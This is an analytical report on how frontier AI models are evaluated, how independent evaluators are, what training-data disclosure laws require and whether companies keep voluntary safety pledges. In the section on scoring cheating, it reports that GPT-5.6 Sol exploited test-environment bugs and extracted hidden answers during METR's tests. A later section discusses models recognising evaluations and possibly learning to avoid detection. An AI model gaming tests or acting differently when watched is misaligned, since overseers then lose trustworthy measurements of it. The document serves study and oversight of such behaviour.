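A model can fail a task on one attempt and pass it on the next, so testers have to repeat the test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over the whole simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May it reported 6 of 10 for a later checkpoint. With only ten attempts each, these results don't establish that the model had become twice as good.

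Ten attempts can't support that conclusion. The Wilson interval, a common formula for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For *n* attempts with a share *p* of successes, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10 this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10 it comes to (0.792 ± 0.359)/1.384, or about 31% to 83%. So a true success rate anywhere from 31% to 60% is compatible with both results.

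The overlap doesn't prove that the checkpoints are equally good, but even if both had a true success rate of 45%, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a gap of three or more successes. The later checkpoint was also the first model to complete UK AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence of an improvement.

More attempts would narrow the intervals. With 30 successes in 100 attempts and 60 in 100, the intervals would be about 22–40% and 50–69%, which no longer overlap. But each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so a hundred could use ten billion, and that expense would burden a small developer more than Anthropic.

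A standard would also have to define success over several attempts, because an attacker who can try again doesn't need every attempt to work. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Without a shared definition, one developer could accurately report a success rate of 30% while another reported about 97% for the same model.

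### How should testers score a model that cheats?

METR usually expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment or extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same set-up. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

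| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, even though they come from the same runs of the same model. If a company's safety framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. A company that could choose the rule after seeing the results could easily avoid the safeguards.

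None of the rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underrate the model. Counting it as a success may overrate the model's software skills, though finding a bug in the test is also a skill, and an alarming one for some threats. Leaving such attempts out gave METR no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Long tasks were scarce to begin with. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

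A standard could at least require testers to define cheating and choose the scoring rule before they run the test. NAAIMES recommends a similar step, preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before working on the model. The standard would also have to specify the exact instructions, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

Partial success raises a similar problem. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint finished the attack on the simulated network in 30% of its attempts, but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%). The success rate is more relevant to whether the model can carry out the attack alone, while the average number of steps is more relevant to how much it could help a human who takes over when it gets stuck.

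Finally, the tester writes a report, which should give the model version, the state of its safeguards, the budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the uncertainty. NAAIMES also wants evaluators to keep complete logs so that someone else can check what the model did. Its members think a report template would be useful, but by February 2026 they had not agreed on how flexible it should be.

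### What governments have learned from testing together

NAAIMES has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it held a pilot exercise in which members compared how they had tested a model and discussed how differences in method had affected the results. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well the two could work together.

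The second exercise, in February 2025, tried to improve testing across languages, because models may follow safety rules in English but break them in another language (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

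The same nine took part in the third exercise, on AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. The United States, though a member, is on neither list. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the results' publication to July 2025, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the design.

Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages, from French to Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people in the participating countries checked their judgments. Even in its best language, one agent passed only about 57% of the time and the other about 35%. Models in an earlier exercise, which tested conversation, had reached about 99%. The comparison is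 rough because the models and topics were different, but it suggests that a model that is safe as a chatbot can be unsafe as an agent.

The AI judges did badly too. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans. A standard that let developers use AI judges without human checks would probably make models look safer than they are.

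The United Kingdom led the other half, on cybersecurity. Testers from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of tasks, with ten attempts per task, and then varied one setting at a time. One model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other barely changed. Faults in the test environment occurred in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved those tasks by other means, but the faults may have caused some of the failures.

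The participants were more interested in methods than in the models, which they did not name. The exercises therefore show that governments can run tests together and learn from the differences, but not that they could jointly test an important new model in the few weeks before its release.

In July 2026 the network published its first guide to best practice, which includes the rule of thumb about setting tasks aside. The guide covers automated tests of ability, such as questions a computer can mark. It explicitly leaves out red-teaming of safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a human do something harmful. These are the tests that matter most for the threats in the Paris Call. Members plan to work on guidance for agents next.

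The guide builds on a draft that NIST, the American standards institute, still had open for public comment in March 2026. NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Whoever drafts the Paris Call's common framework will therefore have to do much more than adopt the guide as it stands.

### What would a shared repository add?

Evaluators now publish results in blog posts, company documents and reports, in different formats. The repository that the Paris Call signatories agreed to create could make these results comparable. If it listed the two results for "The Last Ones" with the checkpoint, token budget and number of attempts for each, a ministry without a testing institute could judge how much the gap between them mattered. If it also included protocols, new evaluators wouldn't have to invent their own.

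Some material would have to stay confidential. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with findings about how to get round a model's safeguards. Harmless test questions often need protection as well, because a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's next score would then mean little.

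A public entry for a test on biological weapons might describe the threat in general terms, the procedure, the scoring and the overall result, but leave out the questions and the model's answers. This is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders can't check whether the questions were any good. A second government institute could repeat the confidential test and publish only whether it got a similar result. The Paris Call doesn't provide for this, though the joint exercises suggest NAAIMES members could manage it.

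Selective publication would be harder to prevent. A company that runs five evaluations and submits only the two most flattering would give a misleading picture even if every number were accurate. Clinical researchers have long had this problem, and they register trials before starting them to address it. Signatories could likewise be asked to list each planned evaluation in the repository in advance, so that readers would notice if a result were missing.

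### Who should do the testing?

How independent an outside evaluator needs to be depends on the evaluator's purpose. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some third-party assessments serve mainly to add specialist knowledge or extra capacity at busy times, rather than to check a developer's safety claims. A biologist whom a company hires to write difficult questions need not be independent of it, but someone who is supposed to tell the public whether the company's claims are true should be.

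METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to the second kind of work. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it understood this review as a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also relied partly on test scores from OpenAI in judging that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

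A standard could deal with the veto fairly easily by letting the developer remove trade secrets and dangerous details from a report, but not its conclusions, and having the evaluator note each removal. Guaranteeing access is harder, since a company can always decline to invite a critical evaluator back. METR lists three reports it produced without company involvement, all on models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.

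Money is the other source of suspicion. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and free tokens. METR benefits from both, and a company could withdraw them.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that the evaluators favoured by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have ties to him and his company. The magazine says that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, pays for part of the work of METR, one of these evaluators. It adds that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

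METR discloses the family connection on its *Holden Karnofsky* page, which describes him as a former unpaid adviser who, through his wife, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's own statements neither confirm nor disprove the claim about funding. METR says on its "About" page that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, so a grant from it would not contradict that. The page also names many donors, and Open Philanthropy is not among them, but the list ends with "many others".

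METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder once said that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI laboratories, other than senior decision-makers, if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

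The American Conservative also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, but this misreads the announcement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such work, and doesn't describe the sum as a fee. The magazine is right that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly for now.

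Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. They can observe a model during training and talk to the people building it, which should reveal things that a tester with only the finished model would miss. But Anthropic pays for their work and they will spend their days with its staff, which could make them less independent. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. In the long run, it wants governments or a pooled fund to pay for the work, and it is discussing a pilot with METR in which METR would use its own resources.

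A pooled fund would be better than direct payment, provided the developers don't choose the evaluator. An auditor who can lose a client by being too strict has a reason to be lenient, and this reason largely disappears if someone else assigns the work. But no arrangement will produce evaluators without any ties. METR's founder pointed out that to follow the laboratories' increasingly complex safety arguments, METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at those laboratories. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague or a spouse at an AI company would exclude many of the most competent testers. A standard would do better to require disclosure and to keep people with a direct financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

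### What a standard can't fix

Tests become outdated quickly. In the network's 2025 exercise, testers doubled the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million and got almost no additional successes, but they warned that this might not hold for more capable models. Less than a year later, on a different test, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. It also solved all six of UK AISI's longest short-form cyber tasks every time, even with the lower limit, so those tasks can no longer distinguish it from a better model. A standard that prescribed particular tasks and token budgets would soon measure very little. It would be safer to prescribe the procedure and replace the tasks regularly, though this makes scores from different years harder to compare.

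Red-teaming of safeguards is hard to standardise for a different reason. Testers are looking for weaknesses that nobody has thought of, which a checklist can't include. Developers who know the checklist can also train their models to resist the specific attacks it lists. A standard could still specify how many hours the testers spend, what expertise they have and how much access they get. "Six specialists failed to get round the safeguards in three weeks" is more informative than "the model passed". Including these details would also let readers see when the testing had been weak.

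Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so easy to see. METR says it might be more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional test before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

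Even an excellent test can't show whether the model has already seen the answers. A high score on a biology exam may mean that the model understands biology, or only that the exam was among the billions of pages it was trained on. Using private questions reduces this risk, but an evaluator would have to know what was in the training data to rule it out.

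## How much must developers disclose about their training data?

None of the international accords requires developers to tell the public what they trained their models on. The closest is the G7's 2023 Hiroshima code, which suggests that developers might be open about data. Binding laws in the European Union and California go further, but a company can apparently comply with them and still reveal rather little.

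The main passage on data is the last of the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It encourages developers "to take appropriate measures to manage data quality, including training data", to reduce harmful bias. These measures "could include" transparency, training techniques that preserve privacy, and tests of whether a model leaks confidential information. A company that filtered its data carefully would therefore be following this action even if it disclosed nothing about what the data contained.

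Other parts of the code add little. Developers should try to make their datasets traceable, but this is to support testing, and the records can stay inside the company. They should also publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The G7's list of what the report should include has items such as red-teaming results and the model's main limitations, but not training data. Where developers share information about risks and incidents, they should safeguard intellectual property rights. That protects a novelist whose book is in the dataset, but also gives a developer an argument for keeping the dataset secret.

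The Seoul commitments don't require developers to disclose their training data, and the New Delhi commitments cover only data on how people use AI. In the Paris declaration, which Government.nl reproduces, developers promise to disclose their models' known risks. Under that promise, a company that knew its model sometimes repeated people's medical records would have to disclose that risk, but not where it got the records.

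### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it. This led to a questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which companies answered in 2025, has four questions that bear on data. Three are about conduct: how the organisation promotes data quality and reduces bias, protects intellectual property, and protects privacy. Only the fourth is about disclosure. In it, companies say whether they provide information, "as appropriate", about the sources of their training data, including the sources of annotations (the labels and ratings that people add to data). A company can answer "no" and still complete the questionnaire.

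Under the OECD's rules, organisations must report every year and answer every question. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD also tells organisations to leave out confidential or proprietary data, so a company that regards its list of sources as proprietary has a good reason not to supply it.

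*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the 24 organisations that reported in 2025. They include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the other six companies that the Dutch list names as signatories of the Paris declaration. Microsoft's report is 60 pages long. Anthropic's is 10 pages, less than half the length of the report from MGOIT, a Romanian firm in the OECD's smallest size class. The study, published by the think tank Brookings, recommends stronger verification of what organisations report.

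Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is short partly because many of its answers are elsewhere. It answers the question about testing, for instance, by referring readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. This saves the company from writing everything twice, but a reader who wants to compare two companies has to follow the links, and a company can change the linked pages after the OECD has checked them.

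The OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* replaces many of the open-ended questions with boxes to tick. The OECD now asks how, rather than whether, a developer provides information about its data sources. This question is less strict than it sounds, because the options include "protected information sharing" and "regulatory reporting", so a developer that tells only a regulator can still tick a box. It can also tick "not applicable".

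A new question covers safeguards for lawful data use and transparency in training. Some of the options describe real restraint, such as refusing data from websites known for large-scale piracy, or respecting robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages of a website to avoid. Others involve very little restraint, such as carrying out cleaning or tokenization "as part of a transformative data preparation process", since every developer of a language model has to turn text into tokens before training. "Transformative" is also a term from American copyright law, where it helps a defendant argue that copying was "fair use" and needed no permission. A company that selects this option is therefore mainly telling the OECD what legal defence it would use.

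### What European and Californian law require

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty applies whether or not a company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

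California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The two laws overlap, but each requires some things that the other doesn't.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; general descriptions of most private ones | Sources or owners of the datasets |
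| Websites | The top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content; for small firms, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer | No separate list |
| Size | Broad bands for each type of content | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers |
| Copyright | Measures to respect owners' opt-outs | Whether the datasets include protected material |
| Licences | Whether the developer has licences from rights holders, and for which types of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
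| Personal data | Whether the developer used data from its own users | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| AI-generated data | Whether the developer used it, with details of the models that produced it | Whether the developer used it |
| Dates | When crawling took place and when data collection ended | When collection took place and when the developer first used the data |

Neither law requires developers to list individual works or disclose the price of any licence. According to the AI Act's preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets (information that is valuable because competitors don't have it). The template protects them mainly by using broad ranges and general descriptions. The EU's AI Office can ask for much fuller documentation of the data, but it must keep trade secrets confidential.

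OpenAI's completed forms show how little the general descriptions can convey. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI ticked the highest band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. The band below runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, a ten-thousand-fold range. The highest band has no upper limit, so 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would get the same tick. OpenAI described the text as a multilingual mixture that included "general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code, and other text". The entry for GPT-5.2 is identical except for the model's name. This wording is so general that it could still apply if the data had changed a lot between the two models, though perhaps the data hardly changed.

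The form for GPT-6 Astra is a little more informative. In it, OpenAI disclosed that the training data included audiovisual content in the form of captions, transcripts and metadata. A documentary maker can learn from this that OpenAI used text from videos, but not whose videos it used.

The list of domains is probably the most useful part of the template for rights holders. A newspaper can check whether its own domain is listed and, if so, ask for payment. But a small blog is unlikely to be in the top 10%, and a novelist whose book a company copied from a pirate site would have to look for that site's domain rather than her own.

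AB 2013 exempts some systems, such as those for national defence, but it has no express exemption for trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, that the state was taking this property without compensation, and that the law unconstitutionally compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, partly because xAI had described the threatened secrets only in general terms. The preliminary ruling didn't settle how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

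A developer can test that vagueness by publishing a disclosure with little detail. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston accuses Anthropic and its competitors of not taking the law seriously. He noticed that Anthropic's disclosure looked like the work of its chatbot, Claude, which tends to produce similar headings and bulleted lists. This is weak evidence, because people write in that style too, and a document that Claude drafted could still be accurate and complete. It would be more damaging if the disclosure didn't identify the datasets' sources or owners, which the law expressly requires.

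### How open companies are in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures how much companies disclose about their main models. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the fall may be partly due to the researchers revising the indicators and adding companies such as xAI. Training data was one of the subjects on which they found companies most secretive.

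The scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image generator Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose most of what the researchers look for. Disclosing as much might hurt OpenAI more, because IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and has less to lose if others copy its methods.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's assessment of Anthropic, quotes the company as saying that its crawler follows robots.txt and avoids pages that require a password or sign-in. The report also observes that Anthropic's privacy documentation doesn't identify specific sources for Claude 4. OpenAI similarly says that it uses public datasets, web crawls and private data from partners, and that it leaves out sources it knows to have paywalls or to have opted out. A publisher can't tell from either company's statement whether its articles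 are in the dataset.

### Who gains from disclosure?

Choosing and cleaning data is a large part of building a good model, so secrecy protects the companies that do this best. If the leaders had to describe their data in detail, newer companies could avoid some expensive experiments. But a newcomer that had to describe its own data might attract lawsuits it couldn't afford.

Detailed disclosure can help entrants, as Meta's first LLaMA model shows. In a February 2023 paper, Meta listed the model's data sources and the share of the data that came from each. Within two months, the start-up Together and its partners had released RedPajama, an open dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens that followed Meta's recipe. Anyone could then download the data to train a similar model, although they still needed the computers. The descriptions in OpenAI's forms wouldn't have been enough, because nobody can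 rebuild a dataset from the phrase "general web content".

Meta's list also included Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, using the paper as evidence. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, it described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta may have decided on this before the lawsuit, but other developers could easily see that its earlier disclosure had been used against it. Meta won on fair use in June 2025, after nearly two years of litigation that Together might have struggled to afford.

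Rights holders can gain large payments as well as information. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. The authors learned of the downloads at the centre of the settlement from evidence that Anthropic had to hand over in court, rather than from a public summary. Such a summary would mainly help authors earlier, when they are deciding whether they have grounds to sue.

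Liability of this kind depends on how many works a company copied, and hardly at all on its ability to pay. At the same rate, a start-up that had copied 5,000 books, one hundredth as many as Anthropic, would owe $15 million. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in the month it settled. The cost of a defence can also put a company out of business before a court rules. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI tool for legal research, closed in early 2021 and blamed the expense of a copyright suit that the publisher Thomson Reuters had brought the year before. The court didn't rule on fair use until 2025, when it sided with Thomson Reuters.

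That lawsuit shows that litigation can destroy a small firm, but disclosure didn't cause it, so it doesn't show that a disclosure law would lead to more litigation. Authors could also fairly reply that a small company has no more right to pirated books than a large one. The worry is stronger for companies that have done nothing illegal or whose legal position is unclear. They may have to defend themselves for years because they described their data honestly, while a rival that described its data vaguely is left alone.

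The safest response is to buy licences, which favours companies with money. OpenAI's May 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Few start-ups could pay about $50 million a year for one group of publications. Most of the pressure to buy licences comes from copyright law, but disclosure adds to it by making unlicensed copying easier to detect. Neither the EU nor California requires companies to publish what they pay, so a newcomer can't count on knowing what its rivals paid when it negotiates its own licences.

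The open web is also becoming a less reliable alternative, because websites rapidly added restrictions on AI crawlers from April 2023 onwards. A company that copied pages before they were restricted may still have them, but a newcomer that respects the restrictions has to pay for access or do without.

Incumbents don't all benefit equally. OpenAI has pointed out that, unlike larger AI companies, it doesn't have "a large corpus of data collected over decades". The remark is self-interested, but it fairly describes OpenAI's position next to Google, which owns YouTube. Expensive licences would hurt OpenAI more than Google, and a start-up more than either. xAI, founded in 2023, went to court against AB 2013, fearing that competitors would learn from its disclosures. If xAI is right, mandatory disclosure can expose a challenger's secrets as well as an incumbent's.

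The accords can have had little effect of this kind, because they don't require anyone to publish anything about data. To the extent that they matter here, they favour incumbents by not requiring them to disclose their most closely guarded secrets. Governments that wanted to help entrants could ask the largest developers for detailed public descriptions of how they select, mix and filter data, and let small developers report individual sources confidentially to a regulator. Confidential reporting would protect start-ups from some lawsuits, but it would also make it harder for authors to find out that a start-up had copied their books.

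## Do signatories keep their promises?

Companies have mostly kept the promises that cost little and are easy to check, such as reporting what a model can do. They have done much worse on the expensive ones, and several of the largest developers have weakened their promise to stop, which could have cost them the most. The Paris Call is too recent for compliance studies, so the evidence comes from earlier texts.

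### What companies could show the White House

The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), concerns national commitments. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The study covers what the sixteen had done by the end of 2024.

The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to red-team, for example, became three questions: does the company test its models internally, does it bring in outside experts, and do the tests cover all the listed risks, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves? The researchers then looked for answers in the companies' published documents, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations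 of company and question. They disagreed on about a quarter, partly because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled those cases.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated content | 92% |
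| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they got the marks for watermarking without doing anything. The other eight still averaged 84%.

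Companies did worse on red-teaming than their frequent talk about it might suggest. Of the sixteen, seven had documented internal red-teaming and eight had documented external red-teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI could show that their tests covered every listed risk. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

The weakest area was the protection of model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a stolen model. Wang and colleagues give two averages for it because they score Palantir inconsistently. The average is 17% if Palantir scores zero, as in their text, and 23% if it scores 100%, as in their tables, but this commitment ranks last either way.

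But a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company with excellent security might say nothing about it, because the details would help a thief, and it would score the same as a company with no security. A high score doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either, because the researchers gave credit for convincing public descriptions and could not check whether the companies did what they described.

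They also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The scores also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done so anyway, because that is how they sell the models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the promises better, so much of the difference may have existed before anyone signed.

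The market leaders did best. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. A large company can pay people to write the policies and safety reports that earn points in the study. But money can't fully explain the scores, because Apple came last.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published the safety framework that was due by February 2025. Four companies have since joined the original sixteen signatories.

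The latest full count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), dates from December 2025, ten months after the deadline. By then, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight include all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Comparing the lists of names shows that the remaining five are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

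At least two of the eight had still published no framework by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, lists Mistral and Z.ai as signatories without a framework. In November, Mistral then signed the Paris Call, which does not require companies to have kept their previous promises.

Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the promise, which also covers thresholds and a duty to stop. METR found that nine frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies' frameworks had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

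On a strict reading, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down what they promised in Seoul. That reading may be a little harsh, since METR looked for thresholds based on a model's capabilities and the Seoul text would allow a company to define its thresholds differently. But some frameworks plainly have another purpose. Cohere's deals mainly with problems such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes.

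### Grades for 2026

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that wants much stricter control of advanced AI. For the index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F. The institute converts the grades into points, up to a maximum of 4.3.

Anthropic scored highest with a C+ (2.66 points), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Meta followed with 1.32, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each scored just under 0.9. The experts gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

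These grades measure how safe the experts think a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, didn't sign the Seoul commitments, so they can't have broken them. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't work out why one company got a C and another a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts have prominently warned about AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

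The evidence behind the grades is more useful for judging whether companies keep their promises. In a survey by the institute, Anthropic and Meta said they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still working on theirs. The institute can't verify such claims. Its experts also found that almost no company lets a truly independent party review its safety evaluations.

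OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after broad internal use. In Seoul it had promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but it is unclear from the text whether internal use counts as deployment. No other company disclosed this timing. The others may do the same or worse, and a study that relies on disclosure will tend to make the more open company look bad.

The institute also recorded which of its nine companies had answered the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had answered it, but Meta, xAI and Mistral, which all have their headquarters in G7 countries, had not. The three that didn't answer broke no promise, because companies never signed the code individually as they signed the Seoul text. But governments can't learn much about the industry as a whole from the questionnaire if half of the eligible developers in the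 index don't answer it.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company pledged to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. The company would now consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.

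Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems. A company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that build an equally dangerous model anyway. Without those customers, it has less money for safety research and less influence over what its rivals do.

This is a serious argument, and it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. It shows that a promise to pause alone is expensive and might achieve little, but a leading company that stopped and explained why would still give governments strong evidence of danger. The Seoul commitments were an attempt to solve the problem of pausing alone by having the main developers make the same promise at the same time.

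The new policy fits badly with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, with no exception for a company whose rivals keep developing theirs. Because that promise is in the Seoul text itself, Anthropic can't amend it by rewriting its own policy. Anthropic could reply that the signatories expected their approaches to evolve and agreed to explain any changes, which it has done, but that covers only changes to a company's own framework.

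Anthropic is still a signatory to a promise that its policy no longer supports. Rewriting the policy was arguably not yet a breach, but it would be a breach if Anthropic kept developing a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds.

Other companies have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. In its earlier framework, as METR quotes it, Meta said that if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, "we will stop development". METR counted six companies whose frameworks had thresholds and both conditions for halting. Four of them are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute's index doesn't cover the other two, Microsoft and G42.

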